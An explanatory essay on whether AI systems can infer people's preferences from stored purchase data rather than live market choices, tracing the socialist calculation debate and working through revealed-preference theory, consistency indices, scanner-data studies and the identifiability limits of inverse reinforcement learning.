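# Can preferences be learned from stored data, or only from live market choices and prices?

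## The question and the four claims behind it

Economists and computer scientists both try to find out what people want. In this debate, a *preference* is a person's ranking of options, such as tea above coffee or a day off above a day's extra pay, whether or not the person has stated it or acted on it. Nobody else can observe the ranking directly, so researchers infer it from purchases, survey answers, ratings, written text, or replies to questions they ask in real time. AI developers now do this on a large scale. Some economists, many of them in the Austrian school (the tradition of Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek), object that such inference can never replace markets, because people reveal, combine and partly form their wants by trading at prices.

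The objection came up again in August 2026, when Martin Sandbu, European economics commentator at the Financial Times, argued that AI might make a planned socialist economy realistic for the first time. INDEP, an international network for democratic economic planning, reported his argument in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). The economist Craig Pirrong replied on his blog, Streetwise Professor, in *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*. His post quotes Sandbu's disputed claim that AI might go beyond price information altogether by predicting who wants, needs or can produce what, and at what cost, "better than market prices could ever summarise".

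Pirrong conceded that a model with his income, address and buying history might guess which car he would like. This concedes more than his tone suggests, since much commercial prediction is of this kind. He doubted that the model could learn how he weighs leisure against the things money buys, because that is private and may change from day to day. He thought producers' knowledge would be even harder to collect, because machines break, people find better ways to run them, and workers never put much of what they learn into words. He added that the transactions an AI would learn from exist only because people act in markets.

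### The planning debate

Both men place their disagreement in the "socialist calculation debate" of the last century. After the First World War, the Viennese economist Otto Neurath argued that wartime planning had shown a government could run a complex economy, perhaps without money, as Lynne Kiesling recounts in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, replied that such a government could not calculate. His argument concerned production goods, such as machines, raw materials and half-finished parts. If the state owns them all, nobody trades them, so they have no prices and the planner cannot tell whether one way of making something wastes more than another. He was much less worried about consumers. He expected people under socialism to swap their rations. If one cigar came to exchange for five cigarettes, the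 administration would have to respect that rate and could infer changes in demand from changes in the rate. He thought that deciding whether a society wants 1,000 hectolitres of wine rather than 500 of oil requires no calculation, only the will of the people concerned.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered Mises in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism* (1936). He proposed keeping a free market in consumer goods, and so still relied on consumers' live choices, but a Central Planning Board would set the prices of inputs, raising a price when demand exceeded supply and lowering it when supply exceeded demand. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, then moved the argument from calculation to knowledge. He argued that the facts a planner needs exist only as fragments scattered among many people, and that they include ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know".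 That claim is far more relevant to machine learning than Mises's point about production goods. A planner might know exactly what consumers want and still have no way to price steel, so Mises's conclusion, even if correct, does not settle whether an AI system can learn a person's wants from data.

### Preference, willingness to pay and price

People in this debate easily confuse three things. A *preference* is a ranking. *Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up for something. If she has *m* dollars to spend, it is the largest sum *w* such that she ranks having the good and *m* − *w* dollars at least as high as having *m* dollars without the good. Because the definition includes *m*, her willingness to pay can rise with her income while her ranking of goods stays the same. A *price* is the sum at which buyers and sellers trade. It depends on both what everyone would pay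 and how much there is to sell.

Suppose a seller has two concert tickets and three people want one. Ada would pay at most $60, Ben $40 and Chloe $25. Any price between $25 and $40 sells two tickets. At $30, the sales record shows that Ada and Ben each valued a ticket at $30 or more. It does not show that Ada would have paid double, or that Chloe, a student with little to spend, ranks the concert above everything else she could do that month. If the seller finds a third ticket and wants to sell all three at the same price, that price must fall to $25 or below, although nobody's wants have changed.

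Mises made the same distinction. He wrote that judgments of value rank things but do not measure them, and that exchange value arises from the interplay of the valuations of everyone who trades. So a program's perfect forecasts of ticket prices would not be enough to determine any one person's ranking. Inferring prices from preferences is easier, at least on paper, because anyone with the three figures and the number of tickets can work out the range of workable prices before any ticket is sold. The two camps dispute whether anyone could obtain such figures for a whole economy, and whether the figures exist before people bid.

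### Four claims in one critique

Marian Tupy and Peter Boettke stated the modern critique in a Wall Street Journal op-ed of July 2025, which Human Progress republished. They were responding to three proposals. The law professor Ted Parson had imagined "Max", an AI that leaves markets running and corrects prices with taxes and subsidies. The computer scientist Spyridon Samothrakis had proposed data hubs with learning algorithms that schedule production, and the economist Leo Schlichter had proposed an AI system that would take in people's needs through "participatory dashboards" and feedback loops. Tupy and Boettke replied that prices emerge from competitive bidding, so they are not ready-made facts that a computer can collect. They added that an algorithm has only past data and cannot anticipate new tastes. They also argued that people must bear the losses from their mistakes: "Without consequences,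 algorithmic outputs fail to elicit true valuations". Boettke and Giguère later sharpened the point about prices in *Markets and Machines*, arguing that would-be planners treat prices as inputs when they are outputs of a process of discovery.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* relies more on *tacit knowledge*, which a person can use but cannot fully put into words. Its example is a bank manager who senses during a meeting that something is wrong with a borrower. A dataset of such meetings might include the transcript and the loan's outcome but omit the handshake and the pauses, so whoever compiled it has already decided what matters. The essay concedes that machines can now drive, although the philosopher Michael Polanyi had used driving as an example of a skill that no schooling in theory could replace. It replies that driving is physical and narrow, while business is social.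 That may be true, but it makes the limit of machine learning something to test case by case, whereas the essay had set out to show a difference in kind. The essay argues separately that trading changes the traders, so market coordination is "partly constitutive of the preferences and knowledge it produces", and a plan would destroy the system it had to model.

These texts contain at least four claims, and different evidence would count against each.

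The *revelation claim* is that only costly choices show what a person wants. Tupy and Boettke's sentence about consequences is a version of it. The strict claim is false if survey answers or other costless signs improve a forecast of what people will later buy. A milder version, that costly choices show more than costless signs do, would be false only if the costless signs forecast as well as past purchases. Neither version is an objection to using stored data, since a till receipt records a costly choice.

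The *dispersion claim* is that wants and circumstances are so scattered, tacit and changeable that people can gather them only through prices. It has supporters in the AI industry, including the company Thinking Machines, which cited Hayek for the view that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting", according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report quoted in DBx (2026). Refuting the claim would require a system without prices that gathered what many people knew and wanted, kept up as it changed, and allocated goods about as well as a market.

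The main reply so far is theoretical. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) model a firm with a headquarters and two local managers. When only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the firm produces more if they also own the shops and equipment that go with it, which is Hayek's conclusion. Once AI makes that knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both, and the case for central control strengthens with the gains from coordination. Their example is Walmart, whose head office may now use machine learning on point-of-sale data to learn more about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream than a shopkeeper once knew. The model shows what follows if AI can codify local knowledge, but how much of it AI can codify remains an empirical question. Walmart's data also come from sales at prices.

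The stronger *formation claim* is that preferences do not fully exist until people choose and trade. If so, a dataset compiled beforehand cannot record a complete ranking, because there wasn't one yet. Evidence against the claim would be people ranking unfamiliar goods the same way before and after buying and selling them. In support of the claim, the Cosmos Institute cites the Sony Walkman, which Sony's co-founder Akio Morita launched in 1979 although company surveys had found no demand for a tape player that could not record. The Institute's essay concludes that the product partly created the preference. But the surveys would have had the same result if people already had tastes that a Walkman would satisfy but could not picture the device. The problem would then be one of revelation, because the tastes existed and the surveys did not detect them. The Walkman example alone cannot show which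 explanation is right.

Pirrong's remark about vanishing transactions is the *dependence claim*, which holds that markets produce the data about what people want and that this data would stop coming if prediction replaced trade. Kiesling makes a similar point in Knowledge Problem, arguing that data arise when people act on their own judgment in an economy with prices. A working system that had given up trade and still obtained fresh evidence of what people wanted, good enough to allocate by, would refute the claim. Unlike the other three, this claim assumes that market records are informative today, since otherwise the planner would lose nothing without them. It also assumes that trade stops, whereas Marginal Revolution's *AIs and Spontaneous Order* (2025) predicts that millions of AI agents will themselves buy and sell and so help to form prices.

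None of the four claims implies another. In a village with one shop, purchases might be the only trustworthy sign of what people want, but a single ledger would still hold them all, so revelation would be true and dispersion false. In a city of millions who have settled tastes and answer every question honestly, but whose needs change by the hour, dispersion might be true even though revelation and formation would be false. Readers who discover what they like by borrowing from a free library are forming preferences through choice, and the library keeps collecting loan records without any sales, so at least the part of the formation claim that concerns choosing can hold where dependence fails. And if firms commissioned accurate surveys only because they had goods to sell, the surveys would end when the selling did. Dependence would then be true, even though the survey answers had revealed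 what people wanted without their having to spend anything.

Participants in the debate accept some of the claims without the others. APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026), a Dutch pension investor's reply to Sandbu, allows that AI might solve today's information problem, down to how many pairs of trousers and shoes people need. It still rejects central planning, arguing that demand for something like the iPhone often becomes visible only after someone supplies it.

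### Stored or live, market or non-market

The critics also tend to confuse whether data are stored or live with whether anyone pays. *Stored data* are a fixed record, made earlier, that the learner cannot add to. A *live choice* is one a person makes now, in response to an offer or question that the learner or someone else has just put to them. Both stored data and live choices can occur with or without payment.

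| | Market: people buy or sell | Non-market: no purchase |
|---|---|---|
| **Stored** | Supermarket scanner records, such as Walmart's point-of-sale data | Survey results and written text, such as Sony's consumer research |
| **Live** | Auctions, such as those for electricity | A/B tests and direct questions, such as Schlichter's dashboards |

In an A/B test, a company shows two randomly chosen groups different versions of, say, a web page and compares what they do. The test belongs in the bottom right cell if the versions differ in layout and users buy nothing, and in the bottom left if the versions differ in price and the company counts sales. The row depends on the learner's position. An auction is live for the auctioneer, who can call another price, and stored for a researcher who downloads the bids a year later.

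The op-ed by Tupy and Boettke contains two separate arguments. Their complaint that AI processes data "always from the past" concerns the top row of the table, and their demand for consequences concerns the right-hand column. Someone who accepts the complaint about the past has a reason to want live choices, but not yet a reason to want markets, because a system that keeps asking people questions is also live. Schlichter's dashboards are meant to work that way. Someone who accepts the demand for consequences has a reason to distrust surveys, but not receipts, which record purchases people actually made. That demand doesn't require markets either, because people can give something up without buying anything, as when they queue for three hours for a free ticket.

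Central computation is another separate issue, as Pirrong's example of electricity shows. In the United States, regional operators collect offers to supply power and bids to buy it for each location, sometimes for intervals as short as five minutes. They feed these into an optimisation program that works out how much each plant should generate. Pirrong compares the arrangement to the market socialism of Lange and his ally Abba Lerner. The computing is central, but the evidence about wants and costs is live and comes from people who will pay or be paid. An economy could therefore hand much of its calculation to machines without testing the revelation claim.

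The two camps have most in common on scanner records. Shoppers paid for what they took home, the records list the prices, and the learner cannot ask the shoppers anything more. The revelation claim gives no reason to reject such records. Rejecting them requires the stricter notion of *demonstrated preference*, from the Austrian-school economist Murray Rothbard, which holds that a choice shows a person's ranking only at the moment of choosing.

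## What past purchases at known prices can show

A shopper who buys one basket passes up every other basket that the same money would have bought. Revealed-preference theory uses those forgone baskets as evidence of the shopper's preferences. This requires knowing the quantities bought in each purchase and the prices at the time, including the prices of goods the shopper didn't buy.

Economists call a list of quantities a *bundle*. If someone buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost no more, the purchase reveals a preference for A over B. If B would have cost less, the preference is strict, because the buyer could have taken B and spent the change on more of something. Both inferences assume that people pick what they rank highest, but they may not do so because of mistakes or false beliefs.

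### From one comparison to a chain

The American economist Paul Samuelson started the theory in 1938 with the weak axiom, a rule about pairs under which nobody should reveal a preference for A over B on one occasion and for B over A on another. He left open whether this rule captures everything that follows from having a stable ranking, and with three or more goods it does not. In the table, each bundle lists quantities of three goods, and a shopper spends $5 a week.

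| | Cost of A = (1,2,0) | Cost of B = (0,1,2) | Cost of C = (2,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Week 1**, prices (3,1,1) | $5, bought | $3 | $7 |
| **Week 2**, prices (1,3,1) | $7 | $5, bought | $3 |
| **Week 3**, prices (1,1,3) | $3 | $7 | $5, bought |

The shopper chooses A over B, then B over C, then C over A. No two weeks contradict each other, because the bundle needed for a contradiction always cost $7, but no ranking fits all three choices. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed the strong axiom, which rules out such cycles by extending Samuelson's rule to chains of choices of any length.

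Most later work uses a slightly more lenient rule, the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP. Houthakker's axiom forbids every cycle among different bundles, so it rules out a shopper who likes two equally expensive bundles equally and buys one this week and the other next week. GARP forbids a cycle only if, in at least one of its links, the bundle passed over cost strictly less than the one bought. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) writes *x* R *y* when someone bought *x* although *y* cost no more, and *x* P *y* when *y* cost strictly less. A record satisfies GARP if it contains no chain *x*₁ R *x*₂ R … R *x*ₖ with *x*ₖ P *x*₁.

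Anyone who maximises a utility function (a score for each bundle) that rises with every quantity must obey this rule. Each R means that the bundle before it has at least as much utility as the bundle after it, and each P means that it has more, so a forbidden chain would give the first bundle more utility than itself.

### Forecasting from two receipts

Suppose Dana buys only coffee and tea. When coffee costs $2 a packet and tea $1, she buys two packets of coffee and four of tea, or (2,4). When coffee costs $1 and tea $2, she buys (4,2). She spends $8 each time. The other bundle would have cost $10, so she could not have afforded it, and her purchases do not rank either bundle above the other. The record satisfies GARP because it contains no rankings that could conflict.

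The two receipts help predict what Dana would buy in a situation she has never faced, such as having $6 to spend when both drinks cost $1. A bundle with *c* packets of coffee would then contain 6 − *c* packets of tea. At the first set of prices, it would have cost 2*c* + (6 − *c*) = 6 + *c* dollars, which is less than $8 whenever *c* is below 2. Her first purchase therefore showed that she strictly prefers (2,4) to any such bundle. Since (2,4) costs exactly $6 at the new prices, choosing one of those bundles now would break GARP.

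The same reasoning gives an upper limit. At the second set of prices the new bundle would have cost *c* + 2(6 − *c*) = 12 − *c* dollars, which is less than $8 whenever *c* is above 4. If Dana's ranking has not changed and she spends the whole $6, she must buy between two and four packets of coffee. Without the receipts, anything from zero to six was possible, so they cut the range to a third without anyone having to offer her coffee at the new price.

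### Afriat's theorem

The argument so far shows that a maximiser must satisfy GARP. Sydney Afriat proved the converse. His result appeared as a working paper, Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, and then in a journal in 1967. If a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous and concave utility function that rises with every quantity explains all of it. (Concave means that a mixture of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities.)

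The theorem also reduces the search for such a function to arithmetic. A record satisfies GARP exactly when each purchase *t* can have a number *u*ₜ and a positive number *λ*ₜ such that, for every pair of purchases *s* and *t*,

*u*ₛ ≤ *u*ₜ + *λ*ₜ (*p*ₜ·*x*ₛ − *p*ₜ·*x*ₜ).

Here *u*ₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on occasion *t*, and *p*ₜ·*x*ₛ is what bundle *s* would have cost at that occasion's prices. The bracket is the extra money the buyer would have needed to take *s* instead, and *λ*ₜ is the utility of one more dollar on occasion *t*. The inequality means that the utility of *s* can exceed the utility of *t* by no more than the utility of that extra money. If *s* was cheaper, the bracket is negative, and *s* must have less utility than *t*.

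For Dana's two purchases, the inequalities are *u*₂ ≤ *u*₁ + 2*λ*₁ and *u*₁ ≤ *u*₂ + 2*λ*₂. If both *λ*s are 1, any two utilities that differ by no more than 2 satisfy both. Afriat's construction then sets each bundle's utility to the lowest of its ceilings. For *c* packets of coffee and *d* of tea, that is the smaller of *u*₁ + (2*c* + *d* − 8) and *u*₂ + (*c* + 2*d* − 8).

If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are both 0, this function predicts that Dana will buy 3 packets of coffee at the new prices. Raising *u*₁ to 1 changes the prediction to 2.5, and raising *u*₂ to 1 instead changes it to 3.5. All three functions fit both receipts perfectly, but they rank her two purchases differently. A faster computer would not help to choose among them. The receipts narrow her demand to a range but do not *identify* it, meaning that the data and stated assumptions leave more than one answer possible. *Revealed Price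 Preference* (2018) states the general point that if purchases do not reveal one bundle to be at least as good as another, some preference that fits the record ranks the second higher.

Computer scientists have applied the theorem to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes a check of GARP whose running time grows with the cube of the number of purchases, which is manageable for one household. It also notes that the recovered utility is ordinal, so changing its values without changing their order explains the purchases equally well. This is consistent with Mises's view that valuations rank things rather than measure them.

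The theorem assumes that near any bundle there is always another that the person would like better. Without this assumption, total indifference would explain every possible record, because a person who is indifferent among all bundles might buy anything. Dziewulski and colleagues explain that, under this assumption, a concave function can fit any finite record that some ranking can explain. Economists can therefore use a concave function for convenience, but purchase records of this kind cannot test concavity.

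### When purchases contradict each other

Eli faces the same two sets of prices as Dana. With coffee at $2 and tea at $1 he buys (3,2), and with coffee at $1 and tea at $2 he buys (2,3). Each time he buys more of the more expensive drink and spends $8, when the other bundle would have cost $7. His choices therefore reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other, which no utility function that rises with quantity can explain.

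Few real shoppers pass GARP, so economists measure how badly they fail. To compute Afriat's *efficiency index*, economists shrink every budget to a fraction *e* of what the person spent and count a forgone bundle as evidence only if it fits within the smaller budget. The index is the highest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. At *e* = 7/8, Eli's $8 budgets shrink to $7. The forgone bundles cost exactly $7, so no strict comparison remains. At any higher *e* the contradiction returns, so his index is 7/8, or 0.875.

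Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum proposed a different measure in 2011, the money pump index. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it through an imaginary trader who exploits the contradiction. The trader buys each of Eli's bundles at the prices where it costs $7 and sells it to him at the prices where he paid $8. The trader gains $2 on sales of $16, so the index is 12.5%. The Houtman–Maks index is the share of purchases in the largest consistent part of the record, which for Eli is one of two, or 50%. The minimum cost index is 1/16, because removing one of the two conflicting comparisons restores consistency and gives up a $1 difference, out of the $16 he spent.

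Afriat's index applies the same *e* to every purchase, so one inconsistent pair of purchases can determine the score for a record of hundreds. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index can also equal 1 even though GARP fails. This can happen when one of the conflicting comparisons involves bundles of exactly equal cost, because even the smallest reduction in the budgets removes that comparison and, with it, the contradiction.

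### How far more data narrow the answer

Hal Varian's *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982) turned these ideas into a practical method for testing purchases for consistency, recovering the underlying preferences and forecasting demand without choosing a formula for utility in advance. The method generally gives a range, like Dana's two to four packets. Whether that range narrows to a single answer as records grow depends on what else the economist assumes.

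According to the summary in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019), Andreu Mas-Colell showed in 1978 that the preferences fitted to a growing record of purchases converge on the true preference if the observations are rich enough, demand does not react too abruptly to income, and a further condition holds at the edges, where someone buys none of a good. Richard Blundell, Martin Browning and Ian Crawford worked with noisy data and expressed the response of demand to price changes as a set of inequalities about averages. Their approach requires less of the data, but the inequalities may leave a range of answers even in a very large sample.

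In 2006, Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra studied whether a finite sample of past purchases can guarantee accurate forecasts of demand. They found that it cannot if the only assumption about tastes is that they are consistent, because the class of all demand functions is too varied. Some restricted classes are learnable.

Chambers and colleagues studied choices between two options instead of purchases from a budget. In their model, an experimenter gives a subject a series of such choices and fits a preference to the answers. They proved that the fitted preferences converge on a single one under conditions that apply to many kinds of choice. The subject must not have thick zones of indifference: whenever the subject finds *x* at least as good as *y*, they must strictly prefer some option close to *x* to some option close to *y*. The experimenter must eventually use options close to every possible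 option and ask about every pair of the options used. The experimenter must also consider only a *closed* set of preferences, meaning that a sequence of preferences in the set cannot converge on one outside it.

Their example shows why this last condition matters. Suppose Bob prefers larger amounts of something between 0 and 1, and Alice never offers him exactly 0. Someone else might like 0 as much as 1, dislike some tiny amount most, and prefer more from there upwards. If that tiny amount is smaller than any Alice has offered, this preference also fits every answer Bob has given. Alice can ask more questions, but a similar preference with a still smaller least-liked amount will always fit the answers. Only an assumption about which preferences are plausible can rule them all out.

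A second theorem allows for errors in Bob's answers. It assumes that Alice draws the questions at random from the whole range of options, and that Bob follows his true preference more than half the time whenever he is not indifferent. She then picks the preference that conflicts with the fewest of his answers. With enough questions, her estimate comes as close as she likes to his true preference, with a probability as near to 1 as she likes. She does not need to know how often Bob errs.

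For sets of preferences that are not too flexible, the number of questions she needs grows at most in proportion to ln(1/*δ*)/*r*², where *δ* is the chance she will accept of missing her target accuracy. *r* is the smallest drop in the expected share of Bob's choices explained when she replaces his true preference with one that misses the target. If *r* halves, the bound quadruples, so preferences that almost always lead to the same choices can take many questions to tell apart.

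Alice's questions resemble live choices, and in the first theorem she designs them. The statistical theorem requires only that the questions cover the range and arise independently, and Chambers and colleagues mention observational data, where the researcher doesn't control what the subject faced. A stored record could meet that requirement by luck, while a researcher asking live questions can meet it on purpose. Both theorems assume that Bob's preference stays the same from the first answer to the last.

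### Rothbard's objection

Rothbard attacked that assumption in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956), which set out his notion of demonstrated preference. If a man spends an hour at a concert instead of a film, he ranked the concert higher at the time, but Rothbard saw no reason to suppose that the ranking lasts. Samuelson's followers believed they were assuming only consistency, which Rothbard, following Mises, defined as a ranking without circles. In his view they were really assuming *constancy*, that a person keeps the same ranking over time. He thought it was not irrational to change one's mind, though an inconsistent ranking might be.

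He was right as a point of logic, because Eli's two purchases contradict each other only if Eli made them with the same ranking. If Eli stopped liking coffee between the two dates, both choices were sensible. Every test of GARP on purchases made at different times is therefore a joint test of consistent and unchanging preferences, and a failure does not show which condition was unmet. Dana's forecast has the same weakness, because her receipts help predict what she will buy tomorrow only if her tastes have not changed since those purchases.

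But this objection would also undermine the case for relying on market prices. If last week's choice is no guide to this week's ranking, a baker cannot use yesterday's sales to decide how much bread to make. A price formed an hour ago would be no better, since it also records past choices. It would even be impossible to observe whether someone's preferences are consistent, because people choose between A and B, B and C, and C and A at different times.

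Rothbard could answer that the baker is forecasting, whereas he was writing about what economic theory can deduce with certainty. In a footnote he allowed that a statement such as "this person is a smoker", as opposed to "this person is smoking now", is relevant to history and psychology, though not to economic analysis. But an AI system that stocks shelves or allocates flats needs only statements like "this person is a smoker", and needs them to be right often enough. Rothbard's argument from logic cannot establish how often they are right.

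Austrian economists object to more in standard theory than the assumption that preferences stay constant. According to *The Austrian Search for Realistic Foundations*, Bryan Caplan's critique of the school, Mises and Rothbard also rejected utility functions, indifference and continuous preferences. Little of this affects the basic test, because one can state GARP using only comparisons between bundles, and Eli's contradiction involves neither a utility function nor a tie.

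### How consistent are real purchases?

Researchers can test whether people's tastes stay constant. If tastes changed freely from one purchase to the next, people facing varied budgets would contradict themselves about as often as someone choosing at random.

Chen and colleagues tested this on customers of a supermarket company in southern China. They started with 6,144 people who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020, and 1,055 of them later took part in an experiment. In each of 22 rounds, participants divided 100 tokens between two accounts. Tokens converted to cash at a different rate in each account, and the rates changed from round to round. Each account had an equal chance of being the one that counted for payment, and the researchers paid a random tenth of the participants according to their choices.

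In the experiment the average efficiency index was 0.941, so cutting budgets by about 6% would remove a typical participant's contradictions. Of the participants, 28.2% had no contradictions. The same people's supermarket records averaged 0.946, and 15.5% contained no contradictions. By comparison, only 1.5% of simulated shoppers who chose at random scored above 0.9 on the experimental budgets, and 6.2% did on the supermarket ones.

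The comparison between the two settings bears on Rothbard's objection. Participants made their experimental choices in one session, so their tastes had little time to change, while the supermarket record covers two years. If rankings drifted quickly, the two-year record should look clearly worse, and on average it does not. This is only weak evidence, because the budgets differed and the supermarket data combine each month's meat into one quantity at one average price. A shopper who switches from mince to steak then appears to face a higher price for meat, even though the shop's prices have not changed.

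The supermarket records look less impressive under a tougher test. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets and shuffled that person's spending shares among them 10,000 times. They classed someone as an approximate maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffled records scored higher than the real one. In the experiment 77% passed, but in the supermarket only 23% did. A shopper can fail this test without choosing at random. Someone who spends roughly 70% of the food budget on meat every month has a stable taste, but shuffling such similar shares hardly changes the record. Still, for most of the supermarket shoppers, a score near 0.95 gives little evidence that they were weighing prices against wants.

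People's consistency scores in the experiment also had almost no correlation with their scores in the supermarket. Within the supermarket, scores from different pairs of years correlated only weakly, at 0.11 to 0.19. A learner therefore cannot test a person once and assume that all their other purchases are equally reliable evidence.

Earlier studies found broadly similar results. Chen and colleagues report that Syngjoo Choi and colleagues found an average index of 0.881 in a similar budget experiment in 2014. Echenique, Lee and Shum found 0.976 in grocery records, and Mark Dean and Daniel Martin reported 0.99 from scanner data in 2016.

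*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) reports an average efficiency of only 0.51 in household purchases recorded day by day, much lower than in the earlier grocery studies. Each household had 129 daily observations on average, about five times as many as in those studies. The paper attributes most of the gap to the extra observations, because adding observations to a record can create contradictions but never remove them. It also speculates that the earlier researchers may have hidden contradictions between individual products by merging those products into broader groups and, in one case, by leaving out discounted prices.

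| | Evidence | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Budget experiment | 0.881 |
| Chen and colleagues | Budget experiment, 1,055 people, 22 choices each | 0.941 |
| Chen and colleagues | The same people's meat and vegetables, 24 monthly totals each | 0.946 |
| Echenique, Lee and Shum | Grocery scanner records | 0.976 |
| Dean and Martin | Food and drink scanner records | 0.99 |
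| *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* | Daily household purchases, about 129 days each | 0.51 |

A family that buys coffee on Monday and none on Tuesday probably still has Monday's coffee in the cupboard, so the last row doesn't show that households waste half their money or that their tastes change overnight. Monthly totals smooth out such stocking up, along with any real inconsistency. The average score therefore depends heavily on the period a researcher treats as one choice, and there may be no single correct period for bread, coffee and washing powder.

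Imperfect records can still support useful estimates. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) used stored scanner data on about 2.6 million purchases by 2,500 American households over two years to estimate preferences over soda and other drinks. The aim was to study how a cut in soda consumption would affect people's welfare. The analysis excluded households that rarely bought drinks or drank little soda, and a few with very poor consistency scores. The estimates therefore describe regular soda drinkers whose choices were reasonably consistent, but a planner would also have to serve everyone else.

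### No live market, but varied prices

GARP and Afriat's inequalities can be applied to past purchases even if the sellers no longer exist. Dana's two receipts would support the same forecast if both sellers had since gone bankrupt, provided that her tastes had not changed. It also doesn't matter who set the prices. In the Chinese experiment, the researchers chose the exchange rates, and no sellers competed. A rationing office that issued points and changed how many points each good required would create the same kind of evidence, because people would have to give up one thing to get another even if they never traded.

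The learner needs to know what the alternatives cost, but a till receipt lists only the prices of the goods someone bought. *Demand Analysis with Partially Observed Prices* (Crawford and Polisson, 2016) showed that revealed-preference analysis is still possible when some prices are missing, even without assumptions about what those prices were. Most tests on food purchases also assume that the way people rank food bundles does not depend on what else they buy.

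Those prices must also have varied relative to each other. Suppose coffee and tea have always cost $1 a packet, and every week for twenty years Dana has spent $6 on three packets of each. The price of coffee then doubles, and she has $9 to spend, just enough for her usual basket. She could now buy up to four and a half packets of coffee. If her choices are consistent, she won't buy more than three, because any $9 bundle with more coffee would have cost less than $6 at the old prices, and she preferred three of each. But she could still buy any amount from zero to three. The first receipt alone implies this range, and the other thousand or so don't narrow it.

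Such a record would not test Dana's consistency if only her income changed. If relative prices never change, her budgets never cross, so no sequence of purchases could violate GARP. To find out whether she would give up coffee or tea when one becomes more expensive, a learner needs a record from a time when relative prices changed, or someone has to change them now and see what she buys.

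## What a choice leaves undecided about the chooser's wants

Even if someone varied the prices and recorded every purchase, the record would show what the shopper buys at each price but not why, and different reasons can imply very different wants.

Fay buys a $3 cereal bar at a station kiosk every morning. She may simply like it. She may believe the wrapper's false claim that it contains little sugar, and would not buy it if she knew the truth. Or she may know about the sugar, resolve every evening to stop, and give in at the counter.

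Suppose the taste is worth *t* dollars to her, and she would put the harm from the sugar at *h* dollars. Let *b* be the probability she assigns to the bar being sugary, and *s* the weight, from 0 to 1, that she gives later harm when she is at the counter. She buys if the price is at most *t* − *s*·*b*·*h*.

| Explanation | *t* | *h* | *b* | *s* | Highest price she pays | Worth to her if informed and in control |
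|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | $5 | $0 | 1 | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| Misinformation | $5 | $4 | 0 | 1 | $5 | $1 |
| Poor self-control | $6 | $4 | 1 | 1/4 | $5 | $2 |

In all three cases Fay buys the bar at any price up to $5. Her purchases are equally consistent, so testing them against GARP would not distinguish the cases, and neither would trying every price at the kiosk. Yet at $3, buying the bar leaves her better off in the first case and worse off in the other two.

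In his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman criticized revealed-preference theory on the grounds that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. Romeo prefers life with Juliet to death, but he takes poison because he thinks she is dead. An observer who knew that Juliet was alive, but not what Romeo believed, would wrongly infer that he preferred death. Such cases are common because people rarely choose an outcome directly. They choose a package, a ticket or a job offer and expect something from it. Hausman concluded that choices can still be evidence, but that economists need premises about belief before they can infer a preference from them.

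### What the proofs establish

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, faced this ambiguity from the start. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was the best possible and worked out every reward function (a score for each situation, much like a utility function) that would make it so. There are usually many. A man who walks through a park to a café every day may want the coffee, the walk or both. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, though it may not be the true one.

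More varied observations can help. If the park closes and the man takes a bus to the café, he evidently cares about the coffee. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied a model in which people are more likely to choose better actions but don't always do so. They showed that observing people act on the same reward function in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. This favours live choices, because a learner who can change the environment doesn't have to wait for it to change. But the result assumes that the learner already knows how people's wants lead to their actions.

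The usual assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is the option's utility and *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose Gus picks tea over coffee 73% of the time when they cost the same. The formula then implies that *β* times the difference in utility (tea minus coffee) is about 1. He may care a little and choose carefully, with a difference of 1 and a *β* of 1, or care ten times as much and choose carelessly, with a difference of 10 and a *β* of 0.1. He may also prefer coffee but tend to pick what he likes less, with both numbers at −1. Researchers exclude this last case by assuming that *β* is not negative, which they cannot test from his choices alone.

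Prices help with part of this problem. If Gus picks each drink half the time when tea costs 50 cents more, tea is worth 50 cents more to him, however careless he is. This assumes he would rather have more money than less. It also works only when errors are random, so it doesn't work for Fay, whose errors are systematic.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that knowing what a person would do in every situation is not enough to determine what the person wants. They split a person into a reward function, which represents the wants, and a *planner*, the process that turns wants into actions, biases included. Every reward function remains possible, because some planner would turn it into exactly the observed behaviour. An AI that acts on its best guess cannot rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst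 possible one.

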